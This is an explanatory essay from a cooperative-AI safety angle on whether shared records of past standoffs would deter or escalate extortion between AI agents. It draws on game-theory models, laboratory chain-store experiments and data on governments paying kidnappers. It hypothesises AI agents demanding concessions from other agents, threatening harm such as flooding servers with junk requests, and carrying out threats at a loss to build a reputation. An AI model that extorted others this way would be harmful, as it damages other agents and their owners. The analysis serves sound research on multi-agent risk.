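# Would public records of past standoffs deter or escalate conflict among AI agents?

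## What is a shared record of confrontations, and why might it cut both ways?

A shared confrontation record is a log, open to other agents, of who threatened whom and how each side then behaved. An agent is software that pursues a goal with some independence, usually for a person or a firm, such as by buying, booking, trading or negotiating. Agents with different owners will sometimes compete for the same thing, and some may resort to threats. Any agent could use the log to look up what another did the last time it made or received a threat.

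A complete entry would name the two parties, the demand, the threat, the answer and the outcome. For instance, an entry might describe how one agent demanded computing credits from another, threatened to flood the other's servers with junk requests, was refused, and sent the requests. The agent that makes the demand and threat is the threatener, and the agent that receives them is the target. Their encounter is a standoff, in which the target must yield or resist, and a threatener that meets resistance must carry out the threat or back down. A concession is anything the threatener demanded that the target gives up.

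An agent planning a demand would search the log for targets that tend to give in. A target facing a new demand would check whether the threatener has ever carried out a threat. Agents with no dispute might consult the log before choosing a trading partner.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes one way to create such a record. If every agent had a unique identifier, others could attach a history to it and build a reputation system, like those online marketplaces rely on because their buyers and sellers are nearly anonymous.

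### Extortion, deterrence, resolve and strength

Extortion means demanding something by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. She has no other reason to buy the advertisements. If Bob gives in, Alice wins the market without spending anything, but if he refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and he is worse off too.

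The qualification about independent reasons matters because a log that simply listed "threats" would group Alice with a supplier that warns a customer it will stop shipping unless the customer pays its bills. The supplier also attaches a consequence to a demand, but it would have good reason to stop shipping to a non-payer anyway. Whoever keeps the record therefore has to decide what counts as a threat.

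Deterrence uses a threat to stop somebody from doing something, while extortion uses one to get something out of them. Both can occur in a single standoff. A target that makes it known that it never gives in to extortion is trying to deter it, by threatening to let the damage happen and leave the threatener with the losses from carrying it out. Hammond and colleagues similarly observe that an agent can use commitments, which bind it to a course of action, to threaten others or to protect itself against threats, as with a policy of refusing to negotiate with terrorists.

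Resolve is willingness to accept the losses of a fight rather than yield, while strength is the ability to win it. A strong agent may have little resolve because it has a lot to lose, and a weak one may have plenty because its owner has instructed it never to yield. An outsider can often estimate strength in advance from an agent's budget or computing power. Resolve is harder to see, and past conduct is one of the few things that reveals it. An agent has a reputation for resolve when other agents believe, based on that conduct, that it will resist or will carry out its threats. This inference is uncertain because a target that resisted may have been determined or strong, or may have guessed that the threat was empty.

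### One standoff in numbers

Suppose a threatener demands 10, in arbitrary units. If it carried out the threat, the target would lose 25 and the threatener would lose 15. The standoff can end in four ways.

| How it ends | Threatener | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The target yields | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| The target resists and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
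| The target resists and the threatener carries out the threat | −15 | −25 | −40 |

In a standoff that nobody records, between agents that will never meet again, a threatener has no reason to carry out its threat once the target has refused. It can give up 15 to inflict harm that no longer gains it anything, or walk away and lose nothing, so it would rather walk away. A target that works this out refuses, and a threatener that foresees the refusal gains nothing by threatening. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this reasoning to a one-off threat game. In the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remain each player's best choice at every later point in the game, nobody ever carries out a threat.

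A target that believes the threat makes a different comparison. Yielding costs 10, resisting costs 25, so it yields.

In the example, if the target believes the threatener will follow through with probability q, it expects to lose 25q by resisting and 10 by yielding, so it does better to yield whenever q is above 0.4. The threatener estimates the probability p that the target will yield. A bluffer gains 10 if the target pays and loses nothing if it doesn't, so a bluff is worth trying at any p above zero. A threatener that has bound itself to follow through expects 10p − 15(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.6. With the demand and the losses from conflict fixed, both sides' decisions depend on these two beliefs, which a record would change.

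Clifton lists several reasons a target could take a threat seriously even without a record. The threatener can repeatedly carry out its threats against the same opponent. It can remove its own option of backing down, or attach a penalty to doing so. Or it may be disposed to act against its own material interest. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People typically reject unfair offers, even though they would gain more by accepting. AI systems that learn from human behaviour might pick up a similar disposition.

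Clifton also gives a simplified version of the game, in which every threat is credible, with smaller numbers but the same structure (a demand of 5, harm of 10, and a loss to the threatener of 2). Two pairs of choices in it are stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Either the threatener threatens and the target yields, or the target is set on resisting and the threatener doesn't threaten. The running example has the same two stable points if the threatener is sure to follow through. If the two sides aim for different ones, the threatener makes its threat expecting the target to yield, while the target resists expecting that to prevent the threat. They end up in the bottom row of the table, an escalated fight in which neither side gives way and both lose.

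### Why failed bargains between AI agents worry researchers

In the bottom row the two agents lose 40 between them over a demand of 10, and each would have preferred any other row. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, defines costly conflict as an outcome like this, for which there is some alternative that everyone involved prefers. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" in much the same sense and treat it as one of three basic ways in which systems of many AI agents can fail. They worry about extortion partly because threats could become easier to make, and perhaps harder to detect, if AI systems get better at attacking other systems and defences don't keep pace. They also expect agents to become better at binding themselves to a course of action, which helps both honest dealing and extortion. Their example is ransomware, which works better when the attacker can credibly promise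 to restore the victim's data after payment.

In the 2020 agenda, Clifton adds that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously with the parties' capabilities. Clifton also doubts that greater capability would be enough for agents to avoid fights that hurt everyone. Rational agents can still fight because each is unsure how willing or able the other is to fight and has reasons not to reveal its own position. They can also fight because neither can credibly promise to honour a settlement, or because each has committed itself to terms that the other has committed itself to refusing.

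A public record of past conduct should reduce fights that come from uncertainty about resolve, since both sides would know better whom they were dealing with. But it could produce more fights that come from incompatible commitments if it left agents worse off for being seen to give way.

### Two predictions

Both predictions start from the idea that a public record increases what a target loses by yielding. In the unrecorded standoff, a target that yields loses 10. Suppose instead that other agents can read about the standoff, and that one recorded concession would attract two further demands of 10, which the target would also meet. The target then loses 30 if it yields and at most 25 if it resists, provided that the refusal keeps the later demands away. A target that fully believed the threat, and would have yielded in private, now does better to resist.

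On the hopeful view, the record deters threats because threateners can make the same calculation. A threatener that reads the log sees a target that won't pay. It can threaten and back down, gaining nothing, or threaten and follow through, losing 15. Since neither is better than making no threat, it makes none, and the target never suffers the loss of 25 that it was prepared to accept. The theory of reputation for resisting identifies when a target can sustain this. Even its supporters have to allow for initial losses, because somebody has to resist before the log can show any resistance. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives at first while building a reputation that saves more in the long run.

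On the pessimistic view, the sum is right, but a threat may still get made because the threatener misjudges the target or because the target is new and has no entries. In private, a payment of 10 would have settled the dispute with no combined loss. In public, conceding would mean buying off every later reader as well as this opponent, so the target resists, and if the threatener follows through, 40 is lost. The more widely others read the log, the more a target loses by making a small concession, and the smaller the dispute that can end in a fight.

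The disagreement is therefore about how often agents still make threats once everyone can read everyone's history, and about what threateners do when refused. The remaining threats are harder to settle, which matters a great deal if threats stay common but hardly at all if they nearly vanish.

Clifton raises a related puzzle about transparency, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. This works only if the other driver sees it, so visibility encourages reckless commitments. Yet visibility can also prevent them, since a country that watches a rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device before the device is finished. Clifton leaves open which effect wins under which conditions. A confrontation record is a particular case of the same puzzle, except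 that its readers see what agents did in earlier disputes and must guess from that what they will do in this one.

### One-sided and two-sided records

So far the log has mainly exposed the target. A one-sided record contains only how targets responded to threats, while a two-sided record also contains whether threateners carried out the threats that targets resisted.

In the running example, the difference affects the last decision. Under a one-sided record, a threatener that meets a refusal has the same choice as before. It can spend 15 to carry out the threat, or back down and lose nothing, and nobody will hold the retreat against it. The target's refusal, however, is public. The hopeful prediction looks strongest under this arrangement, since the target has a reputation to protect and the threatener has none.

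A two-sided record tracks the threatener's behavior as well as the target's. If the threatener backs down, every later target can see that its threats may be empty, so a threatener with many demands still to make might accept the loss of 15 after all. Two agents with records could therefore end up fighting over something small. But the record also exposes bluffers. In the unrecorded standoff, a threatener lost nothing by bluffing. A target that can look up a history of retreats will put q, the probability that the threat is carried out, well below 0.4 and refuse at little risk.

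It is unclear how many agents would accept losses to make their threats credible. Hammond and colleagues call reputation "dual-use" because an agent could become known for carrying out threats even at a loss to itself. They suspect that this will often be a poor strategy, since the agent must take the loss each time and also escape punishment afterwards. In the example, an agent loses as much by carrying out one threat as it gains from one and a half successful demands. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many later targets read the log.

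Even an accurate two-sided record can't show whether a threatener would have carried out its threat if the target yielded, because the threatener never had to choose between doing so and backing down. An agent that threatened only targets with a history of yielding could build up a long list of successes without anyone learning whether it had been bluffing.

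## How can a record of resistance make extortion unprofitable?

In the running example, a threatener that always carries out a resisted threat breaks even if the target yields with probability p = 0.6 and loses on average if p is lower. A target is therefore safe if threateners think it has more than a 40% chance of refusing, even if refusal isn't certain.

Assume for now that the threatener always follows through. This is the hardest case for the target, because it can't hope the threat is a bluff.

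The break-even point depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, so resistance works best when that loss is large. If the loss were 1 instead of 15, the threatener would break even at p = 1/11, and extortion would stay profitable unless targets refused more than 10 times in 11.

Without a record, a threatener has to treat all targets alike. Suppose that 70% of them yield. Each threat then earns 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 on average, so threateners threaten everybody, and the 30% who refuse lose 25 apiece. Their resolve does them no good because nobody can see it. Once threateners can look up past standoffs, a threat against a known refuser has an expected return close to −15, and they have no reason to make it. (They can also look up who paid, which matters a great deal to the other 70%.)

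### What a concession costs the target

If N later threateners will each demand 10 after a recorded concession, and none will after a recorded refusal, an agent that keeps yielding loses 10(1 + N) in total, while one that resists loses 25. Resisting therefore loses less when N is at least 2, as in the earlier case of a concession that attracts two further demands.

The size of the demand changes this sum a lot. In the table, the harm to the target stays at 25, the threatener's loss stays at 15, and all later demands are as large as the present one.

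| Demand | Later demands needed before resisting is cheaper | Chance of payment the threatener needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 94% |
| 5 | 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 43% |

A target has hardly any reason to fight for its reputation over a very small demand. But small demands backed by expensive threats are profitable only if almost every target pays, because a single refusal wipes out the proceeds of 15 successful demands of 1.

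A record of one concession or refusal may sway only some later threateners, so whether the target should refuse depends on how many of them read the log and how much each changes its behaviour. Suppose ten threateners read it, and a concession raises the chance that each makes a demand from 5% to 15%. The target can then expect one extra demand, which loses it 10. Resisting loses it 15 more than yielding, so it should yield. If a concession raised the chance to 25%, the target could expect two extra demands and should refuse. In the running example, refusing is better when the number of readers multiplied by the increase in each one's chance of making a demand exceeds 1.5.

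All of this takes for granted that later threateners learn something from the log. There is a well-known argument that they shouldn't.

### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) describes a hypothetical chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. Every rival knows how the chain treated the earlier ones. The same game can describe extortion if the chain is the target and each rival is a threatener. Opening a shop is then making a demand, sharing the market is yielding, and starting a price war is resisting.

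If the target faces twenty standoffs, reasoning backwards from the last one implies that every threatener will make its demand and the target will always yield. Nobody will read the log after the twentieth standoff, so the target has no reputation left to protect and loses less by yielding. The last threatener knows this and makes its demand. In the nineteenth, the target would lose 15 more by resisting than by yielding, and resisting would gain it nothing because it will yield in the twentieth anyway. It therefore yields, and the nineteenth threatener, who can work this out, makes its demand too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier standoff, back to the first. This result conflicts with common sense, which suggests that the target should resist early to scare off later threateners and yield only towards the end.

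The conclusion holds even if the target has resisted 19 times in a row. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the next entrant in Selten's game would still expect a peaceful reception, because it is certain about the chain's interests and no past behaviour can change that. On this reasoning, a confrontation record would be useless, since its readers would already know what every target will do.

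Selten called this a paradox because the game-theoretic reasoning conflicted with how he thought people would plausibly play. He argued that explaining human strategic behaviour seems to require a theory of limited rationality. Robert Rosenthal argued that players should treat a game like this as a one-person decision problem and assign their own probabilities to what others will do. A threatener that expects targets to keep behaving as they have in the past would treat a refusal as a sign of more refusals to come, and a target that knows this has good reason to refuse.

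The unravelling needs a last encounter that everybody can foresee, and an agent that serves its owner indefinitely may not have one. Suppose the target gives each future standoff a weight of ρ times the one before, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A target that yields every time loses 10 + 10ρ + 10ρ² + …, or 10/(1 − ρ), while one that resists once and is then left alone loses 25. Resisting loses less whenever ρ is above 0.6, so a target that cares moderately about the future can credibly keep refusing.

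This is only one possible outcome of such a series. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the encounters never end, there is also an equilibrium in which every entrant enters and the incumbent always gives way, whatever has happened before. In the extortion version, a target that resisted would lose 25 and gain nothing, because the next threatener would ignore the refusal. Milgrom and Roberts find uncountably many other equilibria, including some in which the incumbent gives way at fixed intervals and fights in between, and conclude that the theory has no real predictive power here. A log would deter threats in an open-ended series only if its readers shared an understanding of what a refusal implies.

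### A small chance that the target is committed

Selten's argument also assumes that everybody knows the target's losses for certain. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts drop this assumption, and the unravelling stops. In their models, the target has a small chance of being a committed type, which always fights when challenged. Kreps and Wilson's committed type gains by fighting, while Milgrom and Roberts's follows a fixed rule, as an AI agent would if its owner had instructed it never to pay.

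A threatener can't observe commitment directly, but it can draw inferences from the log. Suppose that one target in three is committed and that the others resist half the time. Take 300 targets with no entries and threaten each of them once. All 100 committed targets resist, and so do 100 of the 200 uncommitted ones. The log now contains 200 refusers, half of them committed. A threatener that started out believing that a given target was committed with probability 1/3 should therefore raise its estimate to 1/2 on seeing one refusal. This is Bayes' rule:

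(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

A second refusal would raise the estimate to 2/3 and a third to 4/5. A concession would lower it to zero, since committed targets never concede.

In the running example, a single refusal makes threats unprofitable. Suppose the threatener expects an uncommitted target to yield this time. If it thinks the target has a 1/3 chance of being committed, its expected payoff is 10 × 2/3 − 15 × 1/3, a gain of about 1.7. At 1/2, it expects a loss of 2.5. The 100 uncommitted targets that resisted have each lost 25, but threateners can't distinguish them from committed targets and now leave them alone.

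A refusal is stronger evidence of commitment when uncommitted targets rarely refuse. If they always refused, the log would contain 300 refusers and the estimate would stay at 1/3. Threats would still be pointless, because everyone would resist.

The unravelling stops because the last threatener no longer knows whether the target is committed to resisting. An uncommitted target still yields in the last standoff, but the threatener's choice there depends on the log, so the target has a reason to resist in earlier standoffs.

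#### How small the chance can be

In an example from Kreps and Wilson, entrants initially think there is a 1-in-10 chance that the incumbent is committed to fighting, and an entrant breaks even when a fight and a peaceful reception are equally likely. With more than four encounters to go, even an uncommitted incumbent would fight any entrant, so nobody enters. With four to go, an uncommitted incumbent would probably fight but might give way, and entrants still stay out. With three to go, the chance that the incumbent gives way rises to 60%, and the entrant comes in. If the incumbent fights, the next entrant's estimate that it is committed rises from 1/10 to 1/4, which leaves that entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. If the incumbent gives way, both remaining entrants come in. In this example, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of commitment keeps entrants out as long as more than ten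 encounters remain.

In Kreps and Wilson's main case, keeping one entrant out is worth more to the incumbent than it loses by fighting one. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because the target saves 10 each time nobody threatens it and loses an extra 15 each time it resists. Kreps and Wilson report that the pattern is the same without this condition when the end of the game is far off, though play near the end gets more complicated.

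Milgrom and Roberts put a ceiling on the number of fights, and it doesn't depend on how many potential threateners there are. In the running example, a threatener only makes a demand if it thinks the chance of resistance is below 40%. If the target resists anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the estimated probability that it is committed by at least 1/0.4, or 2.5. If that estimate starts at 1 in 1,000, seven refusals raise it to about 61%, and no eighth threatener will try. The ceiling is 15 refusals if the estimate starts at one in a million, and 22 if it starts at one in a billion. Milgrom and Roberts's own figures are 4, 9 and 14, for entrants who need a 75% chance of a peaceful reception.

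This ceiling is a worst case, but it gives an idea of how much an agent might lose in building a reputation. Seven refusals at 25 each come to 175, as much as a target would lose by paying 17 or 18 times. That is a small loss for an agent that expects a thousand standoffs, but it would ruin one that expects five. If one agent in three is already committed, the ceiling is a single refusal. Milgrom and Roberts conclude more generally that a reputation is worth more, and justifies larger losses, the more often its owner can use it and the shorter the wait between uses. They also expect the incumbent to carry out its threat to fight only rarely, since the threat keeps out all but the most determined entrants.

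#### What threateners know about each other

Finding out that a particular target is uncommitted, for example by obtaining its instructions, may not be enough for a threatener to get around this deterrent. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants in which the earlier one knows for certain that the incumbent isn't a predator. The incumbent fights it anyway, because it can't tell whether the later entrant also knows this. The deterrent disappears only if the knowledge is common, meaning that everybody has it, everybody knows that everybody has it, and so on.

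#### How much the assumptions do

The results depend on a particular kind of doubt. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a game by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they say that nothing in game theory helps one to choose. The effect of a log therefore depends on whether its readers suspect that a few agents never pay or that a few agents have some quite different quirk.

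A record of resistance deters extortion only if challengers take a fight as a sign of strength. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium in which even a committed incumbent gives way, because entrants would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They reasonably rule it out as implausible, but their argument relies on intuition about what entrants would believe.

The model also assumes that a single concession proves the incumbent is uncommitted, and that no later fight can repair the damage. Kreps and Wilson admit that reputation is especially powerful under this assumption because it is so easily lost. If readers of the log allowed for occasional lapses or mistaken entries, a concession would do less damage, and targets would have less reason to resist.

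### What people did in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had volunteers play a chain-store game in which one monopolist faced eight entrants in turn. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single period by giving way, and "strong" ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, which is consistent with reputation models.

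Weak monopolists also fought when the experimenters hadn't assigned anybody to be strong, although Selten's logic implies that they should always have given way. One possible explanation is that the players suspected some opponents of being stubborn anyway. But Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions.

*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) used the same payoffs to test whether people invest more in a reputation when they will face more opponents. Each defender played against either four or eight entrants. Entrants knew that a defender had a one-third chance of being committed, and they saw a small one-sided record of how it had responded to every earlier challenge. An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed away, 160 if it gave way to a challenge and 70 if it fought. Fighting therefore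 earned it 90 points less than giving way, while each later entrant that stayed away earned it 140 more, so scaring off one entrant more than made up for a fight.

The subjects, recruited through a laboratory at Princeton, earned between $18 and $30 for just under an hour. The instructions called them "first movers" and "second movers" to avoid suggesting how they should behave. They played the whole sequence four times, with defenders' types reassigned each time. Defenders chose in advance how they would respond to a challenge, so the researchers could observe their decisions even when no challenge came. In a separate check with a single encounter, letting defenders wait to see whether they were challenged made virtually no difference.

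That single-encounter version also served as a control. With no later entrants to deter, uncommitted defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so a preference for fighting probably doesn't explain the much higher rates in the repeated game.

| | Theory | What the subjects did |
|---|---|---|
| First entrant, four-entrant game | About 36% challenge | More than 80% challenged |
| First entrant, eight-entrant game | Nobody challenges | The vast majority challenged |
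| Uncommitted defenders against the first entrant, eight-entrant game | All fight | Most gave way |
| Uncommitted defenders near the end, both games | Give way more and more often | Most kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant |

An uncommitted defender is indifferent between fighting and giving way when entrants challenge at a rate of 36%. In the eight-entrant game, the theory predicts that entrants challenge at this rate only from the fourth onwards.

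Entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it. From about the third entrant onwards, defenders who had never backed down faced far fewer challenges, even in the four-entrant game, where the theory predicted less deterrence. In both versions of the game, uncommitted defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that period but more in the later ones.

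However, the number of opponents mattered much less than it should have. Defenders who would face eight entrants had more to gain from an early fight than those who would face four, but they were significantly less likely to fight the first entrant.

Tingley and Walter attribute the shortage of early fighting to particular players, as nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. One advised future players to "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time", which is the best choice in any one period but a poor one over eight. Defenders learned to fight earlier as they repeated the game, but after four rounds about half of the uncommitted ones still gave way to the first of eight entrants. Early entrants barely changed their behaviour, and may have resented getting 95 points for staying away while the defender collected 300.

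The excess fighting at the end has a different cause. An uncommitted defender that fights the second-to-last entrant can influence only the last entrant's decision. It loses 90 points for the chance of gaining 140, so fighting is worthwhile only if it lowers the last entrant's probability of challenging by more than 64 percentage points. Tingley and Walter think that defenders rarely noticed this mistake because it lost them few points, and that some may have enjoyed not looking weak. One subject recommended giving way at the end because "At the fourth period no one's going to see the results of your action."

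So a visible history of resistance did deter challenges, but more slowly than theory predicts and with some unnecessary fights. The early testing is worrying for a confrontation record. If many uncommitted targets yield the first time, a threatener has good reason to threaten any target with no entries, and committed targets will have to endure at least one carried-out threat before the record protects them. But AI agents wouldn't have to learn the game from scratch four rounds at a time. Their owners could instruct them to think ahead, although an owner that wants quick results might instruct them to take the 160.

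#### Later tests and their limits

Tingley and Walter report that their eight-entrant results largely match those of Jung and colleagues, who also found that first-time players gave way early. In the earlier experiment, half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had never backed down fought the second-to-last entrant, and Tingley and Walter's subjects fought even more. Tingley and Walter add that Bolton and Ockenfels observed very similar behaviour when defenders responded only after an actual challenge. These similar results make it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one laboratory.

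In a follow-up experiment, *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011), experienced defenders could send each entrant a message saying whether they would fight. The message was free to send and only that entrant could see it, so a defender could break its word without hurting its reputation. Early entrants were more likely to stay away after receiving a threat, even though in theory the messages should have no effect because every defender would claim to be tough. Defenders who had sent a threat were also more likely to fight. Threats can therefore add to the deterrent effect of a record, though they may also draw the sender into a fight.

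Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that the design used by Jung and colleagues simplified the players' choices too much to show how real markets work. The objection also applies to Tingley and Walter's version, which uses the same game. Tingley and Walter themselves warn against applying results from undergraduates to heads of government. The experiments are better evidence that people treat past concessions as an invitation and past resistance as a warning, at least when the history is accurate, everyone sees it and the choice is simply between fighting and giving way.

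### Only the defender has a record

In all of these experiments, each entrant meets a given defender only once, and the defender does not know how the entrant has behaved towards others. Once the defender chooses to fight, the entrant has no further decision to make, because fighting automatically imposes losses on both of them.

In an extortion standoff, by contrast, a threatener can still back down after the target refuses. Many would presumably do so under a one-sided record, so targets could build a reputation while losing much less than 25 per refusal. In that case, the calculations above overstate the losses from resisting.

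If the record covers both sides, one refusal may no longer end the conflict. When Kreps and Wilson let the entrant face the incumbent repeatedly and make each side unsure of the other's resolve, deterrence breaks down into something like a game of chicken, in which both sides may accept losses in the hope that the other gives in first.

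## Does a record reduce extortion or steer it towards those who once paid?

A log that lets threateners recognise refusers also lets them recognise payers. Suppose that half of all targets in the running example are yielders, which always pay, that the other half always refuse, and that threateners always follow through. Without a log, a threatener would gain 10 half the time and lose 15 half the time, an average loss of 2.5, so nobody makes threats. The yielders are safe only because threateners can't tell them from the refusers. Once threateners can look up past standoffs, they can gain 10 from each known yielder, so known yielders lose this protection.

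The log does more good in the earlier case where 70% of targets yield and threateners without a log threaten everyone. With a log, they threaten only the targets who yield, so they never have to carry out a threat. The table shows one round with 100 targets in each group.

| Targets that yield | Log | Threats made | Threats carried out | Threateners | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
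| 50 in 100 | Complete | 50 | 0 | +500 | −500 |
| 70 in 100 | None | 100 | 30 | +250 | −1,450 |
| 70 in 100 | Complete | 70 | 0 | +700 | −700 |

Across both groups, the log raises the number of threats from 100 to 120 and cuts the number carried out from 30 to zero. Targets lose 1,200 instead of 1,450, but threateners earn 1,200 instead of 250. So a log can make extortion more common and far more profitable while reducing the damage it does.

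The higher earnings would presumably attract more threateners, and they might ask for more than 10. A target that is sure a threat is real does better to pay any amount below 25 than to refuse. If the log shows how much each target paid, the next threatener can use that amount as its opening demand.

### Filling in the log

The table assumes that the log already covers everyone, but somebody has to make the first threat against each agent. In the 50% group, that threat loses 2.5 on average, though half the time it uncovers a yielder. If the threatener can collect from each yielder once more, that adds an average of 5 per first threat, which more than covers the loss.

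A threatener has less reason to test strangers when the results go into a shared log than when it keeps them to itself, because other threateners can read the log too. If 20 threateners are equally likely to make the second demand, the one that took the risk of testing the stranger can expect only 0.25 from that demand.

In the 70% group, first threats are profitable on their own, and the log fills up quickly. Testing 100 strangers leads to 30 fights, the same as one round without a log, so the log starts preventing fights in the second round. In the 50% group, testing 100 strangers leads to 50 fights and a combined loss of 2,000 that would not have occurred without a log. Some testing continues indefinitely because new agents keep arriving.

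Yielders can also start refusing. An agent that threateners can identify as a yielder should expect at least two further demands, so it would lose less by refusing. The agents that go on paying would then be those that can't survive a loss of 25, or whose owners care only about the near future. How far a log steers extortion towards them depends on how many others start refusing, and on whether threateners choose their victims by past conduct.

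### Kidnappers and governments that pay

Over several decades, governments have built public reputations for paying kidnappers or refusing to. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the American policy to 1973, when the terrorist group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the group murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Britain also refuses to make concessions. Several other European governments reportedly pay, although they deny it.

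David Cohen, then a senior US Treasury official, said in 2012 that kidnappers seeking ransoms distinguish between governments that pay and those that don't, and prefer not to take Americans or Britons. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested this by comparing the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay. Its model treats the number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an underlying rate, which can shift at dates estimated from the data, and measures how much the rate rises after kidnappers win concessions.

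Between 2001 and 2013, such successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%. The researchers conclude that Britain and the United States avoided an 87% increase in the typical rate of kidnappings by refusing, though they expect terrorists to keep taking some British and American citizens for publicity.

Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions in each group, according to the same study.

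| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for American hostages than for any other group, despite the official policy against concessions. Other governments sometimes paid, and the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping Iran would get hostages in Lebanon released. During the sales, the kidnappers released some captives and took more, which gave them what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of hostages to trade. An accurate log would have included these deals, whatever the government said in public.

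Other researchers doubt that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* covers 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016, and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped. The United States had the most hostages (225), followed by Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137). According to Jenkins, a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found that jihadist groups mostly seized people opportunistically, and that kidnappings of French citizens had not noticeably increased despite France's reputation for paying.

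These totals are weak evidence against deterrence because they leave out how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. Americans could top the list just because so many work abroad. Brandt and colleagues largely avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time, but kidnappings and concessions could still rise together because a gang grew stronger, without the concessions causing the extra kidnappings. Jenkins adds that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were operating in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

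Jenkins, who admits to being "on soft ground", judges that there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals prevent it. That seems to me a correct reading of the numbers. A public record would tend to strengthen the encouragement from concessions at least as much as the deterrence from refusals.

#### Reasons to ignore a refusal

Jenkins lists three reasons why a policy of refusing might not deter kidnappers: they may not know about it, believe it, or care. A log would help with the first two. For instance, some terrorists thought rescues and escapes were really secret deals, and a reliable entry could correct that belief.

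Jenkins considers the third reason the most important. Kidnappers may want publicity, a shield against bombing or an excuse for murder, and they can get any of these even if their demands are refused. When the Uruguayan government refused to release prisoners in 1970, the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group, killed an American adviser and kidnapped the British ambassador a few months later. The running example leaves out threateners that gain from carrying out a threat. Strictly speaking, they aren't extorters, but a log might list them as extorters.

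#### When kidnappers move on to somebody else

Unlike Uruguay, Brazil gave in to kidnappers' demands. In September 1969 it released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Over the next 15 months, urban guerrillas also seized the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador. The government complied each time, and the number of prisoners released rose to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. This is roughly what one would expect if each group had read how the last kidnapping ended.

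The Argentine government took a hard line, so the guerrillas there switched to companies, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A reputation for refusing can therefore protect one target at the expense of another. If a log showed that AI agents acting for banks never pay, extortionists might concentrate on agents acting for small shops, and the drop in threats against banks would overstate how much extortion the log had prevented.

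In all three countries, kidnappings had declined by the mid-1970s. Jenkins attributes this mainly to governments destroying the groups responsible, often brutally. In the United States, families routinely paid ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping stayed rare because the police usually caught the kidnappers. In the running example, a penalty averaging more than 10 per threat would make threatening even a known yielder unprofitable. However, Brandt and colleagues found that deaths among terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the predominance of religious fundamentalists.

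#### Who suffers when a target refuses

According to Loertscher and Milton, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that such groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Jenkins cautions that hostility towards the United States probably explains part of the gap.

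Countries that have paid ransoms may suffer especially large losses when they try to stop. New America's researchers say that France's efforts to move towards refusal in 2010 led to more deaths among its hostages. In the reputation models, one concession proves that a target isn't committed to refusing, so it can't expect kidnappers to believe its first refusal after that.

A government that refuses to pay ransom gains a reputation for refusing, but the hostages suffer for it. An AI agent's owner could be in the same position if the agent handles other people's data or money. The owner might then refuse demands too readily, since it gains the reputation while its customers bear most of the harm.

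### Ransomware

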